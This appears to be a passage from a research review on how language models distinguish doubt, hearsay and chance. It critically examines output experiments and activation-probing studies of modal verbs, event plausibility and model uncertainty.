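For example, Qwen3-8B raised its estimates by 15.9 points after strengthening facts and lowered them by 21.3 points after weakening ones, so $s$ was 18.6. When the same sentences were presented as hearsay, the changes were 15.0 and 18.3 points, so $s$ was about 2 points smaller.

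Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way with particular settings. When the new sentence was presented as fact, all 15 moved in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, with an unreliable reduction of 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B, which moved slightly more after hearsay.

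These effects are mostly modest. Jhang decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 points was too small to matter. Six configurations reached 5 points on average, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which lost 8.9 of its 28.9 points, clearly exceeded that threshold after allowing for sampling error. Small differences between models may mean nothing, since on the same 120 items Qwen3-8B lost 1.7 points when Jhang ran it locally and 3.8 through an online service. It is also unclear how large the reduction should be, because the annotations give only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

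Hearsay also produced more reversals, in which the estimate moves the wrong way. The share of reversals rose in all seven configurations where Jhang compares the two wordings, for instance from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of movement as well as shrinking it.

Some of the increase in reversals could still be a side effect of the movements getting smaller. When asked the same question twice, OLMo-2 gave answers that differed by 7.7 points on average, and random variation of that size can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one. This explanation is less convincing for gpt-6.1-sol, whose answers differed by only 2.3 points but whose reversals still rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

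A few reversals are far too large to be noise. One caption describes two college football players during a game, and the new sentence adds that the players are all ten years old, which should lower the estimate. Gemma 4 26B's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as a fact, but rose to 100% when the prompt presented it as something someone had said. Ignoring the absurd rumour, which would be reasonable, would have left the estimate at 80%.

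The main weakness of the experiment is that the introductory words differ along with the source. "Learned" implies that the sentence is true and "said" doesn't, so a model could have picked up a habit of discounting whatever follows "someone said" without working out what the report is worth as evidence. A better comparison would use both phrases in both versions and exchange what follows them:

- Here is something else you learned: the players are all ten years old. Someone said that the stadium has a new roof.
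- Here is something else you learned: the stadium has a new roof. Someone said that the players are all ten years old.

A model that reacts only to the presence of "someone said" would treat these cases alike. A model could still react to the phrase immediately before the important sentence, so the comparison would also need facts and reports in many different wordings.

Jhang also asked for five estimates at once, each with a weight. In 10 of the 15 configurations, the estimates were 4% to 23% further apart after hearsay than after a fact. This is what one would expect if hearsay both moves a model's estimate less than a fact does and leaves the model less sure of it. But Jhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and the differences were about 2 points at most. For Qwen3-8B, the estimates were closer together after hearsay in both runs.

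### Hearsay from better and worse sources

A model that discounts what "someone said" may distrust reports in general or only anonymous ones. Karakaş and Şimşek separate these possibilities in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* by always naming a source and varying how reliable it is. One sentence begins "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", another "According to the lady next door, the water", and the participant supplies the final verb. Grammars traditionally connect the past-tense ending "-di" with things the speaker witnessed and "-miş" with things the speaker inferred or heard about. Here every claim is second-hand, so the experiment tests whether the choice of ending depends on how trustworthy the source is.

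The 75 native speakers completed 20 sentences with reliable sources and 20 with unreliable ones. Almost 30% of all answers used neither ending. Among the rest, "-di" made up 68% after reliable sources and 52% after unreliable ones. So Turkish speakers often use "-di" for a report even though "-miş" is the ending associated with hearsay, and they do so more often when they trust the report. In this task, the choice of ending depends on the degree of uncertainty as well as its kind, so "-miş" couldn't serve as a label for hearsay in a Turkish matched set.

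Karakaş and Şimşek then tested ten language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sentences of each type. One prompt asked for the missing word, another asked for a past-tense word, and a third offered a choice between the two endings. The table shows how much more common "-di" was after reliable sources, in percentage points. For humans, the difference is about 16 points.

| Model | Missing word | Past-tense word | Choice of two |
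|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned on Turkish | 6.9 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Orbita-v0.1 | −14.0 | 18.1 | 7.0 |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded to reliability in much the same way under all three prompts. The effect of reliability on Orbita's answers changed direction between the first and second prompts, though the second result is based on only 44 usable answers. Unusable answers were a problem for most models. With the first prompt, even Gemma-3-27B produced one of the two endings only 64.5% of the time, and one model never did.

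Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, partly because most models scored only 50% to 58% when choosing between the endings. An answer counted as correct if it used "-di" after a reliable source or "-miş" after an unreliable one. But the human answers also score 58% by that standard, the same as the tuned Gemma-2, and that model's shift of 16 points is as large as the human one. The comparison is rough because people wrote their own verbs and saw fewer sentences. Still, a score near 50% on this task isn't by itself evidence of a gap. The models' instability across prompts is stronger evidence.

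None of the differences in the last column is statistically reliable after a correction for testing several models. But with 100 sentences of each type, even a difference as large as the human one isn't reliable after that correction, as the tuned Gemma-2 shows. The prompt also always listed "-di" as option A and "-miş" as option B, so a preference for one letter looks like a preference for an ending. Such a preference can hide a difference between reliable and unreliable sources, though it can't create one. Trendyol-LLM-7B chose B for every sentence, so its answers can't show any effect of the source.

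### How a speaker phrases the claim

English speakers express trust and certainty mainly through separate words. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 types of wording for the same false claim, including these:

- Hearsay: "I've heard that London is the capital of France."
- Someone's belief: "My brother believes the capital of France is London."
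- Authority: "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London."
- Weak commitment: "The capital of France might be London."

Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a false one and used all 19 types for every fact, which gave 65,778 items. After reading a claim that London is the capital of France, for example, a model is asked whether Paris is the capital and then whether London is. If it answers "no" and then "yes", it followed the claim. If it answers "yes" and then "no", it kept to what it had learned in training. They exclude all other combinations of answers, as well as facts that the model got wrong without the claim. A model that follows 30 claims, rejects 60 and gives inconsistent answers to 10 therefore follows 30 out of 90, or one third.

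Du and colleagues ranked the 19 types by this rate for each of 16 models, then compared the average ranks with what random orderings would produce. Claims that cited an authority ranked reliably higher, as did commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Claims with "might" and claims about what somebody believes ranked reliably lower. Hearsay ("I've heard that") ranked neither reliably higher nor reliably lower. Because the test uses ranks, it doesn't show how big the differences are.

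The low rank of "might" is also hard to interpret. Someone who says that the capital "might be London" hasn't claimed that it is, so the answer "Paris" doesn't necessarily conflict with the statement. The same is true of another low-ranking type, "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France". These wordings may rank low because of what they mean, not because they are less persuasive to models. The comparison is relevant to both doubt and hearsay, but its wording varies between types, and only one type uses "might". The results also depend heavily on prior knowledge. The larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than the smaller ones, perhaps because they recall the facts more reliably.

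A model's prior knowledge can interfere with its answer even when the question is only about the speaker. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests whether 10 open-weight models can confirm a belief the user has just stated. The truth of the belief shouldn't matter, but accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones after "I vaguely remember", and 14 points lower for true claims after "I seriously doubt". In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked the claim against the facts. Forbidding such checks in the prompt narrowed the gap and raised overall accuracy, while requiring them lowered accuracy.

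The models could therefore do the task but often answered a different question. The same could happen if researchers ask why a speaker says "may". To make this less likely, researchers can use claims about an unnamed red team, which the model can't check, and state in the prompt that the question is about the speaker's reasons.

### Ignorance and chance at the same probability

All these experiments concern doubt, hearsay or trust. No known output test contrasts ignorance with chance while keeping the wording constant. The closest is an experiment in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), which used strings of zeros and ones instead of sentences. The researchers trained a small model, with about 100 million parameters, to predict the last digit of each string. The first digit marked a question as a matter of ignorance (0) or chance (1), the middle digits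 identified the question, and the last digit was the answer. A model could learn the answers to ignorance questions, because each was drawn at random once and then kept, but the answers to chance questions were always random.

For one example ignorance question and one example chance question, the model at first gave the two possible answers about equal probability. The researchers then put the question and an answer into the prompt. The model changed its prediction for ignorance questions, even if the answer provided was wrong, but not for chance questions, because it had learned that evidence about the answer is useful only for ignorance questions.

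The first digit gives the kind away, just as the word "dice" would in a passage, and the ignorance is the model's own and not a speaker's. The method is still useful because it can separate ignorance from chance when their probabilities are equal. The same idea works with the three raffle-and-draw passages from the previous section. After each passage, researchers could add one of two sentences, ask how likely the red team is to face the champions, and compare the answer with the estimate for the passage alone:

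| Added sentence | Doubt | Hearsay | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carl was at this morning's event and says that the red team will face the champions." | rises | rises | no change |
| "Ana made up what she told me." | no change | falls | no change |

In the doubt and hearsay passages, this morning's event was the draw, so Carl could know the result. If he is right nine times out of ten, the red team's chance should rise from 50% to 90%. In the chance passage, he attended the briefing and the draw is still to come, so his prediction should not change the red team's chance. Ana's report matters only in the hearsay passage, because in the other two she was talking about the raffle for shirts. In the hearsay passage, she said that the red team had won the draw and Ben said that the blue team had. Without her report, only Ben's is left, and the red team's chance should fall to 10% if he too is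 right nine times out of ten.

All three passages start from about 50% and contain the same words, but each kind of uncertainty has its own pattern of changes. A model that always treats what Carl says as true, or always reacts to the news about Ana, gives the same response to all three passages and fails the set. The expected changes of 40 points are much larger than the 2 to 10 points by which repeated answers differed in three of Jhang's configurations.

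As with a probe, researchers should also run the test without the target sentence, because the context alone is enough to work out all six answers.

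## Tests of what language models represent internally

A model's activations at the word "may" can show whether it separates two uses of the word before anyone asks about them. The experiments closest to these minimal pairs compare root with epistemic senses. Others test how models represent the plausibility of an event or their own confidence. None of them separates doubt, hearsay and chance, but a probe for those kinds of uncertainty would face the same difficulties as these experiments.

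### One classifier for every modal, or one for each

A model could represent the epistemic sense the same way for all modals, or it could represent epistemic "may" and epistemic "must" separately. Wagner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Probing BERT’s ability to encode sentence modality and modal verb sense*, investigated which is true of BERT, an early masked model. They trained linear classifiers to predict a modal's sense from the activation at that word. They first used one classifier for all the verbs and tested it on a fifth of MPQA, a collection of 1,201 news sentences. Then they trained a separate classifier for each verb, with new random splits of the news sentences and of 2,453 sentences from EPOS.

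Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, followed by the score for always choosing the verb's most common sense, with the number of test sentences in brackets.

| Modal | Shared, news | Separate, news | Separate, EPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| could | 71 / 67 (45) | 64 / 62 (45) | 84 / 58 (19) |
| should | 93 / 96 (57) | 96 / 92 (53) | 97 / 97 (30) |
| can | 70 / 70 (61) | 69 / 68 (75) | 91 / 91 (34) |
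| must | 100 / 91 (33) | 95 / 87 (38) | 94 / 63 (218) |
| may | 88 / 79 (33) | 72 / 72 (29) | 98 / 86 (213) |

Wagner and Zarrieß call the shared classifier unsuccessful and the separate ones much better. They conclude that BERT distinguishes the senses of each modal but has no general representation of a sense. The results on the news sentences don't support this, because there the shared classifier was more accurate than the separate ones for every verb except "should". Its accuracy works out to 190 of 229 sentences right, six more than constant guesses would get. The separate classifiers got 189 of 240 right, seven more than constant guesses would.

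The shared classifier was judged poor mainly because it was scored by sense. For each verb, the paper averages the classifier's accuracy over the verb's senses, so that a rare sense counts as much as a common one, and compares this average with the most common sense's share of the sentences. That standard is too strict, because always guessing the most common sense would get every other sense wrong and so average at most 50%. For "should", the classifier averaged 65%, which is below the most common sense's share of 96% but above what a constant guess could average. It also beat a constant guess on "could" (68%) and "must" (100%). Its averages for "can" (46%) and "may" (44%) would beat a constant guess if the test sentences contained three senses of the verb, but not if they contained two.

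The large gains for separate classifiers all come from EPOS, which has about seven times as many sentences with "may" as the news collection. Its sentences are probably easier too, because its builders selected them by looking for unambiguous translations. Wagner and Zarrieß added EPOS to the shared classifier's training data, but they tested that classifier only on news, where its score fell from 190 to 183. The separate classifiers' results on EPOS therefore can't be compared with a shared classifier's.

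A direct test of the conclusion would be to train a classifier on the two senses of "must" and apply it to "may". If the classifier still worked, the model's representations of the two verbs would have to share something. A matched set allows the same test for kinds of uncertainty. A classifier could be trained on "may" and "might" and tested on "could", as long as the test situations are also new.

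Even the 98% for "may" fell to 88% when Wagner and Zarrieß applied the EPOS classifiers to writing from eight countries, including Canada, India and Nigeria. Always guessing the same label would have scored 89%. The classifier for "must" did better, scoring 90% against 75% for such guessing. In the Nigerian sentences, "be" appeared near every "may" that the classifier labelled correctly, but near only 5 of the 15 that it got wrong. "May be" is usually epistemic, so the classifier may have relied on "be".

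Wagner and Zarrieß also tested whether a classifier could identify the sense of the whole sentence from the activation at a special token that BERT places before the text. With EPOS in the training data, the classifier labelled 2% of the "should" sentences correctly, compared with 96% for giving them all the same label. In most layers it was perfect on one sense and got almost nothing right on others, as happens when a classifier gives nearly every sentence the same label. Wagner and Zarrieß take this as evidence that BERT doesn't encode modality at the level of the sentence, though they allow that their choice of classifier could explain the result. I find the second explanation more likely than they do, because a score of 2% is a sign of a badly fitted classifier.

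### Comparing one "may" with an average "may"

Başar and colleagues keep the modal fixed in every comparison. For each sense of "may", they take the activations at the word in the training sentences, add up the last four layers and average the results. They then label a new "may" with the sense whose average has the higher cosine similarity to it, and do the same for "must". Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. If $h$ is the new activation and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the averages, the method chooses sense 1 when

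$$\frac{h\cdot c_1}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c_1\rVert}>\frac{h\cdot c_2}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c_2\rVert}\iff h\cdot\left(\frac{c_1}{\lVert c_1\rVert}-\frac{c_2}{\lVert c_2\rVert}\right)>0.$$

They prefer this to a trained probe because a probe shows only what someone can extract from a model, not what the model uses. But the right-hand side is also a linear classifier, whose weights come from the averages, so the same objection applies.

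The tests covered seven models. RoBERTa is a masked model, while GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right. The other four are small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, trained either on about 5 million words of speech to children (CHILDES) or on the same amount of Wikipedia. For each model, the table gives the percentage of root uses it got right, followed by the percentage of epistemic uses. The EPOS sentences stand alone, while the 160 checked items by Tulling and colleagues come with a context.

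| Model (parameters) | EPOS "may" | EPOS "must" | Checked "may" | Checked "must" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (110M) | 95 / 99 | 95 / 87 | 100 / 100 | 93 / 95 |
| CHILDES RoBERTa (12.7M) | 91 / 86 | 70 / 80 | 42 / 55 | 55 / 55 |
| Wikipedia RoBERTa (12.7M) | 85 / 95 | 68 / 84 | 60 / 28 | 47 / 28 |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 27 / 99 | 98 / 19 | 90 / 100 | 93 / 93 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 26 / 99 | 99 / 8 | 97 / 95 | 97 / 97 |
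| CHILDES GPT-2 (14.8M) | 51 / 93 | 79 / 74 | 70 / 68 | 68 / 60 |
| Wikipedia GPT-2 (14.8M) | 60 / 98 | 77 / 76 | 75 / 72 | 70 / 62 |

On isolated sentences, the method labels nearly every "may" in GPT-2 as epistemic and nearly every "must" as root. With a context, GPT-2 gets at least 95% of each sense right. Başar and colleagues attribute the first result to GPT-2 defaulting to the more common sense when the text doesn't show which is meant. In written American English, "may" is mostly epistemic and "must" is mostly root. They suggest that RoBERTa does better on isolated sentences because it can use the words after the modal, such as "be" in "there must be a lower back injury".

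The second explanation fits the small masked models well. They do fairly well on EPOS but score close to chance on the checked items. In the examples that Başar and colleagues print, the only word after the modal is "too", so a model that depends on a following "be" or "have" has no cue to use.

Neither explanation fits the small left-to-right models. Like GPT-2, they get the words to the left of the modal and none to the right. Yet on EPOS "must" they average 76.5% over the two senses, while GPT-2 averages 53.5%. The words on the left must therefore contain a good deal of information about the sense, and GPT-2, with eight times as many parameters, should be able to use it.

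A few very large activations could be distorting the averages and causing part of the problem, though this is a conjecture. Left-to-right models often have far larger activations at the first token of a text than anywhere else. If 5 of 100 activations are 50 times as large as the rest, they contribute 250 units to the sum and the other 95 contribute only 95. "May I" questions begin with the modal and have the root sense, so a few of them could dominate the root average and make every "may" later in a sentence look epistemic. Fragments such as "Must be the wind" begin with an epistemic "must", so they would make later uses of "must" look root. GPT-2 and Pythia show this pattern. Scaling all activations to the same size before averaging would test the idea.

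The same doubt affects a result on the recordings of mothers. Başar and colleagues placed up to five earlier adult utterances, about 20 words, before each sentence. GPT-2's score rose from 26% to 75% on epistemic "must" and fell from 80% to 69% on root "must". The earlier utterances may have clarified the sense of "must", but they also moved it away from the start of the text. Repeating the test with unrelated utterances of the same length would show whether content or position mattered.

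The Wikipedia RoBERTa's scores on the checked items are below chance, at 44% for "may" and 38% for "must", so they need a different explanation. Each target clause occurs once in a root version and once in an epistemic one. If an activation mostly reflects the clause, a test item resembles its twin, which counts toward the average for the wrong sense. Başar and colleagues balanced the senses in their five-way split but don't mention keeping twins together. In a matched set, where every target has two twins, a split that separates them could hide a real distinction.

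The researchers conclude that a model's size matters more than the kind of text it was trained on, because the two small GPT-2 models resemble each other more than they resemble the large one. But the large models had far more training text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more training.

### What the introducing clause gives away

The high scores on the checked items could come from the introducing verb, which changes with the modal's sense. In one root item, Snow White lives in a castle, and "the princess assures that the dwarfs may too". In its epistemic counterpart, trolls turn into stone in sunlight, but "the wizard worries that the dwarfs may too". The subject of the introducing verb also changes, and the omitted verb phrase changes from "live in a castle" to "turn into stone".

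In an appendix, Başar and colleagues remove these cues one at a time. One variant drops the context sentence and keeps the introducing clause. The other keeps the context sentence and drops the introducing clause, leaving "the dwarfs may too" as a sentence of its own. The scores are for "may" and then "must":

| Version | RoBERTa | Pythia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete item | 100 / 94 | 95 / 93 | 96 / 97 |
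| Introducing clause only | 86 / 93 | 91 / 89 | 91 / 90 |
| Context sentence only | 89 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 85 / 78 |

When GPT-2 is given only the introducing clause, which is the part that changes, its accuracy falls by only 5 to 7 points. That clause could therefore account for most of its success on the complete items. It can't be the only cue, because the models still get 78% to 89% right without it. Nobody has asked people to judge the shortened items, so we don't know how many still have a definite sense.

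Başar and colleagues see the effect of the clause as a sign that models use a third person's perspective. But the princess and the wizard both have a point of view, so the root items include a third person too, and a model can't identify the right sense of "may" from the presence of one. It can identify the sense from whether the verb is "assures" or "worries". An activation at "may" that carries some trace of that verb, four words earlier, would be enough to do this.

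Neither the paper nor its appendices include a classifier that uses only words, which would show how well such traces alone predict the kind of uncertainty. In the variant with only the introducing clause, its only inputs would be the subject and the verb. If "worries" or "wizard" recurs in several epistemic items, this classifier could do very well, and GPT-2's 91% would be weak evidence about how it represents modals. If no such words recur, a high score for GPT-2 would at least show that it groups similar verbs together.

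The second measure in the study, surprisal, has the same problem. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

$$S(w_t)=-\log_2 P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

If "may" has a probability of 10% after one context and 5% after another, its surprisal is one bit higher after the second. For masked models, Başar and colleagues hide the modal and use the probability the model assigns it given the words on both sides. In the three larger models, "may" had lower surprisal in epistemic contexts and "must" had lower surprisal in root contexts. In the four small models, neither modal had clearly lower surprisal in one kind of context.

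They interpret lower surprisal as a preference for a sense, but surprisal is a property of the word. "May" could be likely after "worries that the dwarfs" because people often write "may" after "worries that". The appendix supports this simpler explanation. The preference remained without the context sentence but largely disappeared without the introducing clause, even in the larger models.

Surprisal is more useful as a check on a matched set. If "may" is less expected in the chance passages than in the doubt passages, a probe could tell the two apart just by detecting how unexpected the word is.

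### Changing the modal and subtracting the rest

Sridhar and colleagues took the opposite approach and varied the modal, in their prompts that end with A for "must" or B for "might". Despite the title's reference to clinical doubt, the sentences come from a collection of persuasive claims, for instance that governments and technology companies must do more to protect privacy online. Their measure for each layer is the average distance between the two activations at the final letter:

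$$\text{MSU}^{(\ell)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})}-h_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\right\rVert.$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, this distance grew from 2.7 in the first layer to 32.0 in the last. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that later layers respond more strongly to uncertainty. But activations in models of this type generally get larger from layer to layer, so the distance between almost any two prompts would grow too. Dividing by the size of the activations would correct for that. A control in which A is "red" and B is "blue" would show how much of the distance is related to uncertainty.

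The letter is the more basic problem, because A is always the certain option in the printed examples. Suppose the difference between two activations is $a+u$, where $a$ comes from the change of letter and $u$ from the change of certainty. If half the prompts listed "might" first, the difference for those prompts would be $-a+u$, and the two differences would average to $u$. The letter's effect cancels only if the researchers average the differences before measuring length. The formula above measures the lengths first, so the letter would still contribute to every distance.

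Sridhar and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that certain and uncertain prompts form separate clusters. Prompts ending in A and prompts ending in B could also form separate clusters, even if they did not differ in certainty.

Averaging the differences first is how Lepori and colleagues obtain what they call modal difference vectors. "Modal" here refers to whether an event is possible, not to a verb. Their four categories are probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and inconceivable (using yesterday). They start from pairs of sentences that differ in category but otherwise agree closely, and take the activation at the final full stop of each. If $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations for pair $i$, the difference vector is

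$$\bar v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right).$$

The method classifies a new pair by calculating $r\cdot\bar v$ for both sentences and assigning the first category to the sentence with the higher value. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Subtracting the representation of one passage in a pair from the other removes what the two share. Averaging these differences over 100 pairs shrinks those in random directions to about a tenth of their usual size, but doesn't shrink a difference that is the same in every pair. If hearsay passages always contain "told" and doubt passages never do, the difference vector for hearsay will reflect that word as well as the kind of uncertainty.

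### How far a difference vector transfers

Lepori and colleagues also tested their vectors on three other datasets, whose impossible and inconceivable sentences differ from the original ones. The original impossible events violate physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while some of the new ones violate biology, such as being born with wings. The original inconceivable sentences use an abstract thing where a concrete one belongs. In the new ones, a lifeless thing does something only a person can do, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

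In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat a classifier that chooses the sentence with the higher probability. They also beat random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. In smaller models, the vectors transferred less well, and probability distinguished probable sentences from inconceivable ones better than they did.

The most informative pairs are those in which word associations favor the wrong sentence. One pair contrasts a microscope funding scientific research with a traveler funding it. "Microscope" fits the topic better, but only the traveler could provide money. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on such pairs, while the difference vectors reliably separated the two sentences. The vectors also handled pairs with the same words in a different order, although sentence probability did well on those too. A probe for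 kinds of uncertainty would be much more convincing if it passed tests like these.

The vectors also capture some of the variation in people's judgements. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict how many people would call an event possible, and compared this with a prediction from sentence probability. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B on sentences about someone who is about to stay awake:

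| For how long | People who said "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what a model writes by adding them to the activations of two models during generation. With the vector for impossible events, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "telescope" and "microscope". The continuations became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, though some of the output for "inconceivable" was garbled. The researchers call this preliminary, and they compared it only with generation without an added vector. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the surprise comes from disturbing the model at all.

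None of this is evidence about doubt, hearsay and chance, because a sentence about an unusual event, such as chilling a drink with snow, may come from a speaker who is certain that it happened. The vector between probable and improbable events correlates strongly with people's ratings of likelihood, so it measures degree of likelihood. It can therefore help check a matched set. If doubt and chance passages differ along this vector, the model probably represents them as differing in likelihood, even if readers rated them the same.

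The method carries over easily to matched sets, which let researchers calculate one vector from doubt to hearsay and another from doubt to chance. The vector from hearsay to chance is the second minus the first, so it adds no information. Researchers can then test the combination that the three kinds leave out, a report about a matter that is still open. If the model represents reliance on a report separately from whether the matter is settled, the vector from chance to this fourth combination should point in roughly the same direction as the vector from doubt to hearsay. If the two directions are unrelated, a probe that recognises hearsay has learned something narrower than reliance on a report.

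Lepori and colleagues found that models separate inconceivable sentences from the rest first, and improbable from impossible ones last. This order held across model sizes, stages of training and successive layers. The distinction between doubt and chance may also be a fine one, so a failure in GPT-2 would be weak evidence about larger models.

### A model's own ignorance

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) studies a model's own ignorance rather than a speaker's. In its synthetic experiment, a small model disregarded hints about random answers, but the first digit of each question marked the kind of uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can infer the kind of uncertainty from a description.

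Ordinary text has no such digit, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They measured uncertainty about the next token by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

which is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and 3 bits if eight are. They picked places where a small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. If the larger model was nearly certain there, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled it as randomness. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", for example, a small model may hesitate where a larger one doesn't. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and no amount of knowledge would single out one.

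A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA 7B predicted these labels well on Wikipedia articles. It ranked a random case of one kind above a random case of the other 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the small model's entropy alone. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia text, but it still scored 82% on computer code and 88% on questions and answers from a web forum. The researchers also made the token just before the prediction equally common under both labels, much as a matched set keeps the modal verb the same across both kinds of uncertainty.

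These scores come from a simplified task that leaves out cases between the two labels. Including those cases lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75% in one comparison. The labels are also imperfect, because they count gaps in the larger model's knowledge as randomness.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared a probe of this type with another signal, the disagreement among several similar models. They measure disagreement by how much the models gain from pooling their predictions:

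$$\rho=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}L(q_s)-L(q_{\text{pool}}),$$

where $L(q_s)$ is the average surprisal of the actual next token under model $s$ and $L(q_{\text{pool}})$ is the same for the pooled prediction. If all the models agree, pooling changes nothing and $\rho$ is zero. As an estimate of a model's ignorance in a given context, they used the distance between its prediction and that of a larger reference model.

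At the larger sizes they tested, disagreement predicted this estimate better than either the probe or a single model's entropy. That weakens the case for probes as a practical measure of ignorance, but it doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the earlier probe sorted tokens into two groups, while this one had to predict a distance. Several models together also provide information that one model's activations may not contain.

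Disagreement among models also has a limitation, since it can't reveal an error that they all make. For groups of models that differ only in their random starting points or order of training data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement accounts for about 5% to 15% of the models' total ignorance on recent web text. The share depends on how much of the text they assume is unpredictable in principle.

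Both studies measure the model's own uncertainty, regardless of any uncertainty the text describes. After "I watched the coin land, and it came up", neither a small model nor a larger one can predict whether "heads" or "tails" comes next, so the 2024 scheme would label this as randomness, even though the speaker has no doubt about the result.

A model could still use some of the same internal features for its own uncertainty and for the uncertainty a passage describes. To test this, researchers could train one probe to distinguish the model's own ignorance from randomness in ordinary text, train another to distinguish doubt passages from chance passages in a matched set, and apply each to the other's data. If both did no better than guessing, the features would appear to be separate. If the first probe did well on the matched set, researchers would next check whether the model was less certain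 of the next token in one kind of passage, since that alone could produce the result.
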